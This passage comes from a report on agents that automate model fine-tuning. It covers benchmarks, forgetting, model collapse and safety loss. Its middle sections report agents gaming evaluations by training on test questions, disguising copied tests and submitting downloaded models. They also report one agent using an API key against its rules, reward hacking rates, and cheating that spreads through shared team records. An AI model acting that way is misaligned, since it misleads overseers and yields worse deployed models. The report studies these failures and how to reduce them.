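3. A short training run reveals faults such as an empty dataset or a rapidly growing loss.

If a check fails, FT-Agent gets the error message and tries again. After each full run, it studies the scores, the loss curve and a sample of wrong answers. It completed an average of 8.8 attempts per task, compared with 3.7 for OpenHands, a general-purpose agent with the same training tools. 24% of FT-Agent's attempts improved the model, compared with 17% of OpenHands's.

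Li and colleagues report that FT-Agent did best on 10 of the 13 tasks. Nine of the wins are clear, but the tenth depends on how one counts a tie with OpenHands on a patent task and a chemistry result on which the measures disagree. Some of the tests are also tiny. FT-Agent was the only method to score above zero in competition mathematics, but its score of 13.3% means it got two of 15 problems right.

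The comparison with people is weaker still. The human baseline came from practitioners with at least five years' experience, who cleaned the data with fixed rules and tuned the settings by hand. On seven of the 13 tasks, their model did worse than the one they started from. Its accuracy at editing molecules, for example, fell from 22% to zero. An expert who could generate new data, as FT-Agent could, might have done much better.

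It's also unclear how much the early checks contributed. Li and colleagues separately varied the amount of data, the size of the trained model and the planning model, but not the checks. Replacing GPT-5.2 with the older GPT-4o as planner lowered scores by 15 points on a patent task and 16 on a chart-drawing task, so the checks didn't make up for the weaker planner.

FT-Agent found the cause of some failures but not others. Its first attempt at molecule editing scored 2% because it had corrupted the model's vocabulary. It found that fault, corrected the data format, used a chemistry program to discard impossible molecules and trained for longer, which raised the score to 56%. On a patent task where the model was overfitting, it tried one popular technique after another without finding the cause. The score fell to 8% at one point and had not improved by the end.

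### Fixed procedures and one change at a time

*AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent written procedures and ready-made scripts for preparing data, training, evaluation, and planning with a log. The agent can't switch to another training program when something breaks. It has to do a small trial run first, and for supervised fine-tuning it must update all the model's weights instead of training an adapter. On PostTrainBench, GPT-5.4 scored 26.9% with these procedures and 23.2% without them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a weaker model, rose from 12.1% to 19.6%.

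Agents also tend to pick SFT at the start and then only adjust the details, a weakness that *TrainExplorer* addresses. Its planning agent first consults a library of more than 300 papers and lists several suitable methods. Other agents then propose an experiment, write the code and analyse the result. Each experiment changes only one component of an earlier pipeline.

Suppose adding worked solutions to the data raises the score by 3 points and a new way of packing examples together lowers it by 2. An agent that makes both changes at once sees a gain of 1 point and keeps both. If it tests them separately, it can keep the solutions and drop the packing. But testing separately takes more training runs and can miss two changes that only help together.

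TrainExplorer scored 39.0% with the open model GLM-5.2, while Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, scored 31.7% with the same model. TrainExplorer changed its training objective or data source from one run to the next 37.5% of the time, compared with 9.5% for Claude Code.

Both groups removed parts of their systems to see what mattered. Each tested this on only one base model.

| System and base model | Version | Score (%) |
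|---|---|---|
| AutoTrainess, Qwen3-4B | Complete | 32.6 |
| | Without data procedures | 29.1 |
| | Without training procedures | 20.2 |
| | Without evaluation procedures | 24.0 |
| | Without log and planning | 24.1 |
| | No procedures at all | 26.7 |
| TrainExplorer, Qwen3-1.7B | Complete | 37.8 |
| | Without planning from papers | 32.5 |
| | Without one change at a time | 34.2 |

Three of the incomplete versions of AutoTrainess did worse than the agent with no procedures. The parts may depend on one another, since a strict evaluation procedure doesn't help much if the training step saves its model in an unexpected place. But some of the differences could be due to chance. In the March paper, GPT-5.4's overall score had a standard deviation of 2.4 points between repeated runs. If runs are independent, an average over one base model would have about twice the standard deviation of an average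 over four, or nearly 5 points. Variation of that size could produce most of the drops in the table, though not easily the 12.4-point drop from removing the training procedures.

Yu and colleagues' counts of failed commands are more convincing. Removing the evaluation procedures raised the share of evaluation commands that failed from 7.6% to 22.8%. Removing the log and planning instead raised it to 19.6%, because the agent lost track of which model it was supposed to test.

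The baselines vary too. GPT-5.4 without any special system scored 20.2% in the March paper, 19.0% in the list that *TrainExplorer* reprints and 23.2% in Yu and colleagues' own run, which used an H20, a GPU that trains more slowly than an H100. This 4.2-point spread is larger than AutoTrainess's 3.7-point gain with the same model and TrainExplorer's 2.8-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol. AutoTrainess improved all three combinations of model and agent software that Yu and colleagues tried, though, so its gain is less likely to be due to chance. TrainExplorer's 7.3-point lead over Claude Code is larger than the spread, but the baseline comes from the published list, not from a run on the same equipment.

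GLM-4.7's scores are the strongest sign that the surrounding software matters. The model scored 7.5% in the March paper, no better than the base models. It scored 33.4% in the results that *TrainExplorer* lists, using ANDES, a tool that lets the agent order new synthetic data and read a report on its quality. Other differences between the two setups may have contributed to the increase.

Some of these systems' gains may come from fitting the test more closely. After each round, AutoTrainess shows the agent 15 randomly chosen test questions with their correct answers, and the agent writes new training data to address the weaknesses it finds. TrainExplorer also studies results question by question. In their audit, Rank and colleagues classed a similar practice, generating training data from specific test failures, as contamination. FT-Dojo avoids the problem by giving agents feedback on one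 set of questions and computing the final score on another.

### Success rates inside OpenAI

Benchmarks leave out much of what a training team does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete its own research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated rate for tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

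Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for users. This suits an adapter pipeline fairly well. Every training run needs monitoring, but the agent seldom needs to write serving code from scratch because existing servers such as vLLM can already load a new adapter.

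Still, these are a company's estimates of its own agents' work, and a 79% success rate means about one monitoring task in five fails or needs help. If no person supervises the pipeline, other software has to detect those failures. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quotes OpenAI's view that "humans are still central to AI development". He also reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents in a day, far more than a PostTrainBench run costs.

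### How agents cheated on PostTrainBench

PostTrainBench forbids agents from training on the test data, changing the scoring script, or submitting a model that wasn't trained from the one provided. After each run, another agent, based on GPT-5.1 Codex, checks the code for violations. Its instructions describe the code as a student's work. A flagged run gets the base model's score.

Rank and colleagues introduced this judge after early trials in which one agent rewrote part of the scoring software and another downloaded a tuned model instead of training one. When they later audited newly added agents, they found 23 cases of contamination across five agents. The methods varied:

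- MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of the science test and repeated them ten times in its training data. A comment in its code said that the purpose was to overfit to the test.
- Kimi K2.5 put test problems into its training script and labelled them as synthetic examples.
- Claude Opus 4.6 copied programming problems from the test and added "_custom" to the function names, leaving the logic and the test cases unchanged.
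- Opus 4.6 also trained on a public dataset that contained problems derived from the test, which is harder to detect and may have been an accident.

Kimi K2.5 broke another rule. After its own training runs repeatedly produced garbage, it submitted the maker's tuned model instead and said so in its code.

The API key case shows how an agent can lose track of a rule during a long job. Agents had a key for OpenAI's models because the scoring script needed one, and their instructions prohibited any other use. Two and a half hours into a run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it wasn't allowed to use the key to generate training data. After several more hours of failed training, it did so without mentioning the rule. Rank and colleagues think the instruction had probably dropped out of the model's context window.

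Some violations look more like carelessness than deceit. The function-calling dataset has a section named "train" that contains the test questions, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max often trained on it. Renaming copied functions is harder to explain as a mistake. Both produce a misleading score, and a pipeline that released models based on that score would deploy a worse model.

Opus 4.6 had the highest score in the paper and was flagged for cheating most often, 12 times in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues take this as a sign that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. The evidence for a general pattern is weak, because Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and no flags, while Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 were among the weaker agents and cheated in several ways.

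### Shortcuts in the data

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents take a shortcut when an honest solution is also possible. The agents train small prediction models on tables of numbers. Although these aren't language models, the agent's situation is similar because it edits code, checks a public score and tries to raise it. A second, hidden test shows whether the improvement is real.

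In one task, each row of the table belongs to an entity, such as a user or a device, and the value to predict is

y = βᵀx + bₑ + noise

where x is the row's measurements, β says how much each measurement matters, and bₑ is a fixed amount that differs from one entity to the next. The measurements reveal nothing about bₑ. Because the same entities appear in the training data and the public test, an agent can look up an entity's past values instead of predicting. The hidden test contains only new entities, so the lookup fails there. In another task, the public test contains near-copies of training rows. In the last, the labels are coin flips, and the honest result is to report that there is nothing to learn.

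Two language-model judges reviewed about 1,260 runs by seven agents, and 57.1% of their verdicts were reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% for the task with repeated entities, 72.5% for the near-copies and 16.3% for the coin flips. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, 20.8%, partly because more than half of its runs recorded no experiments. Gemini 3.1 Pro had no flags on PostTrainBench but a rate of 62.2% here, so an agent's clean record on one kind of task is weak evidence of how it will behave on another.

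Looking up an entity's history is often good modelling when the same entities will come back, as when a shop uses its regular customers' past spending to predict what they will spend next. In half of the runs, the instructions only asked for a better score, and an agent could reasonably have assumed that the same entities would return. In the other half, the instructions explicitly warned against overlapping entities and duplicates, but the average rate was still 54.0%. Six of the seven agents had also named the shortcut or questioned their own method in most of their runs that both judges called cheating.

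### Cheating in teams of agents

Larger pipelines use several agents that share their results. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how this sharing affects cheating. Agents received programming problems with one faulty test. They could submit correct code that failed the test, report the fault, or break the rules by writing code to pass the faulty test.

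When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of past submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record held any submissions to copy. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When agents working alone received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

From the second round on, the shared record listed each teammate's previous code and labelled it accepted if it passed the tests, so code that passed by cheating would have looked like good work. Vaid's agents wrote code rather than training models, but training systems keep similar records. TrainExplorer's agents read a shared memory of earlier experiments, and AutoTrainess keeps a log for later rounds. If an experiment gets a high score by training on test questions, the record will list it as a success for the next agent to build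 on.

### What reduces the cheating?

Instructions reduce cheating in some models. In Prasad and colleagues' experiment, the warning cut GPT-5.4's cheating rate from 62.2% to 37.8%, but the average across models fell by only 6.2 points, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose from 51.1% to 59.4%. Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they recorded it made almost no difference, with 56.3% cheating when asked and 55.6% when not. On PostTrainBench, the rule about the API key made misuse of the key much rarer but did not end it.

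Vaid's results suggest that removing wording that invites cheating can matter more than adding a warning against it, so a pipeline's instructions shouldn't say that any model above a certain score will be accepted.

Judges that read the code catch cheating that scores don't reveal, such as copied questions with new function names. They also make mistakes, as Rank and colleagues acknowledge, and can only find the kinds of cheating they check for. In one run, Gemini 3 Pro relabelled its trained model as a different type so that the scoring script would use another chat template, the pattern that marks who is speaking. It mentioned this in its final message. According to a May 2026 copy of the *PostTrainBench* website, the team had to repeat runs by five agents because of chat template edits.

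Taking away the means to cheat is more reliable. An agent can't alter a scoring script that runs on another machine, misuse a key it never receives, or copy test questions it has never seen. In Prasad and colleagues' prediction tasks, every solution the judges called cheating did worse on the hidden test than on the public one, by a median of 1.0 on their error measure, compared with 0.01 for honest solutions. The judges had seen the hidden scores, so this doesn't independently confirm their verdicts, but it does show that the gains on the public test weren't real. A hidden test needs protection too, because if the pipeline reports the hidden score after every attempt, the agent can keep whichever version happens to do well, and the test gradually becomes another public one.

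## What does a model lose when it is retrained again and again?

Retraining can make a model worse at things it used to do well, which researchers call forgetting. If each version learns from the previous version's outputs, the model can also stop producing rare cases, which they call model collapse. Models usually forget less when they train on their own successful attempts than when they imitate attempts from another source. Whether the pipeline trains an adapter or all the weights matters less than where the attempts come from. Several remedies work in experiments, but most experiments cover only a few updates in a row, so there is little evidence about what happens to an agent that a pipeline updates every night for a year.

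### How a new skill damages an old one

A model uses the same weights for many tasks. Training changes those weights to reduce the error on the current examples, and if no example comes from an older task, that error doesn't measure whether the model has got worse at it. According to *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), research in 1989 showed that neural networks trained on one task after another could overwrite what they had learned first.

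Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, work out how much damage a small update does. If the model's weights are at a low point of the loss for its old tasks, one training step raises that loss by about

(η²/2) gᵀHg

where η is the step size, g is the direction that suits the new task, and H records how steeply the old loss rises in each direction. Suppose a model has only two weights. The old loss rises by 50 times the square of any change in the first weight, and by 0.5 times the square of any change in the second. Changing the first weight by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the loss, while changing the second by 0.1 adds only 0.005. Two updates of the same size can therefore differ a hundredfold in the harm they do.

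### Measuring what was lost

A pipeline measures forgetting by testing the model on every old task after each round of training. The table shows success rates, in per cent, for a hypothetical shop agent that learns three jobs in turn.

| | Refunds | Deliveries | Invoices | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40 | 45 | 35 | 40.0 |
| After round 1 (refunds) | 80 | 44 | 36 | 53.3 |
| After round 2 (deliveries) | 71 | 82 | 34 | 62.3 |
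| After round 3 (invoices) | 63 | 75 | 81 | 73.0 |

The average score rises in every round, but the agent ends 17 points below its best score on refunds and 7 below its best on deliveries. The refunds score falls by 9 points and then by 8, and either drop alone might pass a release check.

*Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) splits the overall change into two parts. The attained gain is how far the model would have improved if every score had stayed at its best. The unrecovered loss is how far the scores have since fallen. In the table, the attained gain is 41 points and the unrecovered loss is 8, so the net improvement is 33. Shen and colleagues calculate both for each question instead of each task, because a task's score can stay steady while the model learns some questions and forgets others.

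The tests should also cover abilities that nobody is training, such as following instructions or refusing harmful requests. Forgetting should be reported alongside final accuracy, because a model can show little forgetting simply because it learned little. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning, but full fine-tuning ended with higher average accuracy, 64.5% against 59.5%.

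### Does LoRA protect old skills?

Evidence in 2024 suggested that training an adapter makes a model forget less than full fine-tuning does. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama-2-7B on programming or mathematics, then measured forgetting with common-sense and school science questions. After training on programming exercises, the fully fine-tuned model scored 41.4% on these questions and a model with a rank-64 adapter scored 50.9%. A rank-256 adapter matched full fine-tuning at programming and still forgot less. After training on mathematics, the scores hardly differed, with 55.9% for full fine-tuning and 56.7% for a rank-256 adapter after 16 passes over the data.

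Biderman and colleagues chose the learning rate that gave each method its best score on the new task. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) point out that full fine-tuning also forgets less at a lower rate. Across a range of rates, they found for every LoRA model a fully fine-tuned one that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. This result held when they used the same optimizer (the rule that turns errors into weight changes) as the model's original developer. But their only test on a 7-billion-weight model was in mathematics, where LoRA had already shown little advantage in 2024. They tested programming only on the far smaller GPT-2, so LoRA may still have an advantage in programming with larger models.

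LoRA doesn't prevent forgetting. In *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026), a small Qwen model was trained on medical exam questions with either full fine-tuning or LoRA. With both methods, it learned about 27% of the questions it had previously got wrong. It lost 46.5% of those it had previously got right after full fine-tuning and 50.4% after LoRA. Both runs used SGD, a simple optimizer that Liu and colleagues found causes much more forgetting than the usual ones. Among adapters, plain LoRA is a reasonable choice. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compares it with five alternatives, and LoRA caused the least forgetting in 9 of 12 settings.

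### Why training on a model's own attempts does less damage

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, some with SFT and some with RL (GRPO). They then tested each copy on six unrelated benchmarks. Scores on these benchmarks hardly changed as the RL copies improved at the new task, but fell sharply for SFT copies that made similar gains.

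They explain the difference by how far training moves the model's answers from the base model's. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ π₀(y) log(π₀(y)/π(y))

where π₀(y) is the probability that the base model gives answer y, π(y) is the probability after training, and the sum covers all possible answers. It is zero if nothing has changed. The researchers average it over requests from the new task, so a pipeline can compute it without any old test data.

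Suppose a base model answers a delivery question correctly by reading the order page 60% of the time and by asking the carrier's system 10% of the time. The other 30% of the time, it guesses wrong. RL rewards both working methods, so they rise to about 85% and 14% in the same proportion, and guessing falls to 1%. The KL divergence from the base model to the trained one is 0.78. Now suppose SFT uses a teacher that always asks the carrier, and the model ends up doing so 98% of the time, with 1% for each of the other two behaviors. It is right just as often as the RL model, but the divergence is 3.25 because SFT has almost eliminated reading the order page, which also worked.

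The KL divergence from the old model to the new one accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting across both training methods in a toy task with images of digits, and for 71% in the language models. In the toy task, the size of the weight changes accounted for only 34% to 58%, depending on how the researchers measured it, as one would expect if the direction of those changes matters more than their size. Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under simplifying assumptions, RL with right-or-wrong rewards ends at the correct solution closest to the starting model. The proof measures closeness by the KL divergence from the new model to the old, which accounted for 93% of the variation in forgetting in the toy task.

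The most useful result for pipelines is that on-policy data, rather than penalizing mistakes, protects a model's old skills. In a comparison of four training methods, SFT on the model's own correct answers, with new ones sampled as training went on, preserved old skills about as well as GRPO. A method that learned from both good and bad answers written by other sources caused about as much forgetting as ordinary SFT. A pipeline that trains on its current agent's successful runs should therefore get much of this protection, though less if it trains for a long time on one batch, while a pipeline that copies a stronger teacher should not.

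Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) later questioned, in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, whether KL divergence fully explains forgetting. They studied attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information between words. About 68% of the heads that mattered for the task in the base model still mattered after RL, compared with 52% after SFT, even though the RL model had the larger KL divergence. However, they measured the divergence on old tasks, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues' rule concerns the new one. They also applied RL to a model that had already been through SFT, and they tested only one model.

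Many pipelines run SFT first and then RL. *TSRL* (2026) warns that SFT may cause forgetting that RL can't fully repair. RL by itself looks safer. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that models given further RL training lost almost none of their ability to follow instructions.

### Many updates in a row

LoRA can cause more forgetting than full fine-tuning when a model is retrained several times. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024), Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small model that classifies text, on six tasks in turn, merging each adapter into the model before training the next. The two methods did equally well on the first task, but the LoRA models then lost their earlier skills faster, especially at low ranks.

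The researchers traced this to what they call intruder dimensions, strong new patterns that LoRA adds to a weight matrix and that resemble nothing in the original. Each merged adapter adds more of them. When the researchers weakened the strongest one in each matrix of a Llama-2-7B model trained on mathematics, forgetting fell by a third and accuracy by only 0.1%. *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (2026) analyses a simplified mathematical model in which LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning until the network has specialized in its first task, and just as much afterwards. By that account, a pipeline that merges a new adapter every night would forget as much as one that uses full fine-tuning.

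Yu and colleagues tested a loop closer to an automated pipeline. They had two small models answer exam questions in anatomy, then biochemistry, then dentistry, and at each stage they trained a LoRA adapter on the model's own correct answers. Accuracy on the earlier subjects kept falling as training moved on, even though the examples were the models' own. Adding a penalty for changing weights that had mattered for earlier subjects raised the final scores by 0.1 to 1.4 points. Some of that gain may not come from reduced forgetting, because scores also rose by 0.5 to 0.8 points in dentistry, the last subject.

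The same study found forgetting in an agent whose weights never changed. A language model repeatedly rewrote the agent's instructions and sequence of steps after failures on difficult customer-service tasks. The rewrites added so many checks that the agent began to reject valid actions, and it ended up solving 41.8% of the simple tasks. When the rewrites had to preserve what had worked before, the agent solved 52.8%.

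These sequences are short compared with daily retraining, and exam questions don't involve tools. SEAL's gradual decline over successive passages, described earlier, is consistent with these results, but it concerned facts rather than multi-step work.

### Model collapse

Suppose a shop has 100 example conversations, and 2 of them involve a parcel held at customs. A model trained on them writes 100 new conversations, each with a 2% chance of involving customs, and the pipeline uses only those to train the next model. The chance that none of the 100 involves customs is 0.98¹⁰⁰, about 13%. If that happens, the next model has no customs cases to learn from, and neither does any model after it.

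Even when some customs cases survive a round, the proportions also change by chance. The probability that all the customs cases have vanished is just over 50% after five rounds and about 70% after ten. A kind of conversation that starts with 20 examples has only a 2% to 3% chance of vanishing within ten rounds, which is why rare cases disappear first.

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write the training text for the next version, and repeated the process. Later versions wrote more of what was already common and added errors of their own. The damage was much smaller when they kept 10% of the original data in every round.

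Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that people don't usually throw away old data when they generate more. They tested both replacing the data each round and adding to it. In a simple, exactly solvable statistical model, replacing the data made the error grow in proportion to the number of rounds. When the data accumulated, the error never exceeded about 1.64 times its first-round level. This is because the data added in round i make up only 1/i of the data so far, so they contribute 1/i² as much error, and 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to about 1.64. Small language models trained on children's stories showed the same contrast.

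In the shop example, accumulation would keep the two original customs cases. Even if the first round of generation produced no others, the original two would make up 1% of 200 conversations, and the next round would have a 63% chance of producing at least one more.

### Does a verifier prevent collapse?

An agent pipeline that keeps its old examples and adds successful new runs resembles the accumulation case. Users also keep sending real requests, so customs cases still arrive even if the model would not have invented them, and the verifier removes many of the wrong runs. A pipeline in which the model writes its own tasks and only the latest runs are kept is closer to the case Shumailov and colleagues studied.

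A verifier can speed up the loss of hard cases. Suppose 2% of the runs involve customs and a quarter of those succeed, compared with three-quarters of the rest. After the verifier removes the failed runs, customs cases make up 0.7% of the training set. If the model writes the next tasks in that proportion and its success rates stay the same, their share falls to 0.2% after the next round of filtering.

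Shen and colleagues found that rare solutions can disappear even when the questions stay fixed and the verifier is sound. They trained several models with GRPO, drawing at random from the same set of questions throughout. In competition mathematics, the largest model, Qwen3-8B-Base, gained 28.2 points but then lost 17.5 of them by the end of training. In mathematics and programming, average accuracy rose, but the share of questions that the models could solve at least once in 64 attempts fell below the base models' level.

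A model that solves a question 2% of the time has a 73% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. If training on other questions cuts its success rate to 0.1%, average accuracy barely changes, but the 73% chance drops to 6%. A GRPO group of eight attempts would contain a success less than 1% of the time, so the model would rarely have a success to learn from if it were trained on the question again.

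### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into each new round. Shen and colleagues saved successful attempts during RL and trained on them again, giving priority to questions the model rarely solved. This cut Qwen3-8B-Base's unrecovered loss from 17.5 points to 4.5. The attained gain was smaller, at 22.1 points, but final accuracy rose from 34.4% to 41.3%. On a number puzzle where ordinary RL stopped improving within 150 steps, replay raised the final score from 31.8% to 58.6%.

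Replay also works with adapters. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), fine-tuning with plain LoRA caused heavy forgetting. Mixing in text similar to the model's original training data and adding a small penalty on KL divergence cut forgetting more than sevenfold without reducing what the model learned.

Replay slows training and requires storing old examples, which privacy rules may forbid. Old examples can also become wrong, for instance when a shop changes its refund policy. *CLaaS* (2026), which describes a service that replays an agent's own experience, mentions earlier work in which the model writes the practice examples itself. That avoids storing users' data but brings back the risk of collapse. Another option is to penalize weight changes that are likely to harm old skills, as Yu and colleagues did. In *Mitigating Forgetting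 in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), a penalty of this kind preserved about 4 points of accuracy on older skills, though stronger penalties slowed or reduced learning.

Separate adapters prevent overwriting, because training one leaves the base model and the other adapters unchanged. Shuttleworth and colleagues recommend keeping adapters separate over merging them. In the library of lessons that Kansal and colleagues built, the unmodified base model always tries a task first. They ran the GAIA tasks in random order with room for just three adapters, and the success rate rose from 36.4% to 52.7%, although some of the gain came from retrying. The difficulty with separate adapters is choosing the right one. They also don't share what they learn, and an adapter that the pipeline retrains every week can still forget its own earlier lessons.

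A pipeline can avoid that by periodically discarding the adapter and training a new one from the original base model on all the stored examples in random order. In an experiment that supports this, Shen and colleagues used the successful attempts from their RL runs for SFT, once in the original order and once shuffled. Shuffling reduced unrecovered loss in all six settings, though final accuracy was slightly lower in two of them. For a Llama model learning to program, shuffling cut unrecovered loss from 12.4 points to 4.3 and raised final accuracy from 53.2% to 57.0%.

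Starting fresh takes more compute as the data accumulates. If each day adds one unit of data, training only on new data takes 28 units of work over four weeks. Restarting every seventh day on all the data collected so far raises the total to 94 units, and restarting every day raises it to 406. The pipeline also has to save successful runs from RL, or the new adapter will lack what the old one learned that way. Shenfeld and colleagues found that SFT on an RL-trained model's outputs matched RL in accuracy and in how much the model retained, so training on saved runs can probably preserve most of the benefit.

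Distillation from the model's earlier self uses an older version as the teacher. The simplest form penalizes the new version for giving different probabilities from the old one. With adapters this needs little extra memory, but it takes more computation and holds back learning. In Shen and colleagues' mathematics experiments, such a penalty reduced both the gains and the losses, and the models still forgot more than they did with replay. A penalty tied to the base model can protect only the skills the base model already had, not those learned since.

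A newer form uses the current model as its own teacher. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) describes work by Shenfeld and others in which the teacher's prompt includes a worked example and the student's doesn't. The student attempts the task and is trained on the teacher's probabilities for each step. The data is therefore on-policy, as in RL, but the method needs no reward or verifier, so it would suit agent work that is hard to score. It needs good examples, though, and can teach the student only what the model can already do when given one.

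## Can training data make an agent less safe?

Yes, and the examples don't have to look harmful. Fine-tuning on ordinary questions and answers can make a model refuse fewer dangerous requests, and agents that train on their own work can become less cautious. Bad examples in one narrow area can cause bad behaviour in many others, and a teacher model can pass some traits to a student model through data unrelated to those traits. Outsiders can plant examples that change a model's behaviour only when a certain phrase appears. Filters that look for harmful content catch only some of these problems. Mixing in safety examples and testing each new version help, but neither is enough by itself.

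### Harmless examples and lost refusals

Developers train chat models to refuse requests for help with serious harm, such as fraud or malware. Retraining can also make a model lose this habit. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers. They gave the model 330 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, and had GPT-4 score how harmful each answer was. The share of answers with the worst score rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. When they fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-2-7b-Chat, the share rose from 0.3% to 16.1%.

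Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals in newer models. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights. They made 120 with LoRA, using only 1,600 harmless examples each, and 18 with full fine-tuning. In 84 of the 138, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

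The kind of data made a large difference. Across seven of the eight models, training with LoRA on Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 runs. Dolly, another set of general instructions, weakened them in 18 of 21 runs, and a set of coding instructions in 15 of 21. School mathematics problems and medical exam questions did so in only 3 of 42 runs, all with the same model. But *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety after training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems, which caused no such loss in Cao and colleagues' runs with that model. People running a pipeline therefore can't assume that a dataset is safe because it was safe in someone else's experiment.

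The safety of a fine-tuned model also depends partly on chance. Cao and colleagues repeated each run with three random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples. Results for the same model and data typically differed by 5 points, and in one case by 26, so a recipe that passes a safety test once can fail the next time it runs. Full fine-tuning reduced safety more than LoRA did. On the three instruction sets, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 54% to 84% of harmful requests after full fine-tuning and 34% to 59% after LoRA.

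To find out why, Cao and colleagues used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal values. They trained the probes on each original model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the request, the probes separated the two kinds as well as before, even in a model that complied with 92% of harmful requests. At the last token before the answer begins, the separation fell to a median of 38% of its original size in the models with weakened refusals and 87% in the others. The models' internal values still distinguished harmful requests, but the models were less likely to refuse them. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly proposes that harmless fine-tuning disrupts the mechanism that produces refusals but leaves the model able to recognize harm. Cao and colleagues caution that the change they measured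 may accompany the weakened refusals without causing them.

A filter for harmful content won't help here because the data contains nothing harmful. *When Safety Routing Breaks* mentions earlier work that traced the damage to a small number of unusual examples, so removing those might help. Pipelines that turn documents into questions and answers may be especially at risk, since their data resembles the instruction datasets. For example, the electrical-drawings adapter was trained on question-and-answer pairs for 200 steps, the same number as in Cao and colleagues' LoRA runs.

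### Agents that train on their own work

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call it "misevolution" when a self-improving agent changes in unintended and harmful ways. One system they tested, Absolute-Zero, uses reinforcement learning to train a model on coding tasks it writes itself, rewarding correct solutions. The table shows the model's safety before and after this training, in per cent.

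| Starting model | Safe answers to harmful requests, before | After | Refusals to write malicious code, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0 | 59.5 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.8 | 57.0 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 70.5 | 63.5 | 31.3 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 66.5 | 60.8 | 32.5 | 5.0 |

The smallest drop on the first test was 4.5 points, or 18 of 400 answers. But all four models also became less safe on two other sets of harmful requests. None of them was very safe to begin with. When Shao and colleagues repeated the training on two of the models and tested them every 10 steps, safety declined gradually over 200 steps.

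Shenfeld and colleagues found that on-policy data, which the model generates itself, usually protects the model's old skills. But Absolute-Zero became less safe even though it trains on its own attempts.

SEAgent, which operates a computer and sets itself harder tasks as it improves, also became less safe after training. The share of risky tasks in which it completed an unsafe action rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. That share rose from 18% to 71% on tasks with phishing websites but fell from 44% to 13% on tasks with captchas. After training, SEAgent added a horrific picture to a video to frighten viewers, which it had previously refused to do. Shao and colleagues did not compare adapters with full fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether adapters would have reduced the loss of safety.

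They suggest that safety training has only a shallow effect on models, and that repeated feedback makes an agent focus on finishing tasks. The way pipelines select data could make this worse. A refusal doesn't complete the task, so a pipeline that keeps only completed tasks has no examples of refusing. A content filter can't add the missing examples, and Shao and colleagues found nothing explicitly unsafe in the self-generated data for it to remove. A better verifier could help. Microsoft, for instance, excludes a browser agent's run from the training set if the agent takes an irreversible action without asking the user first.

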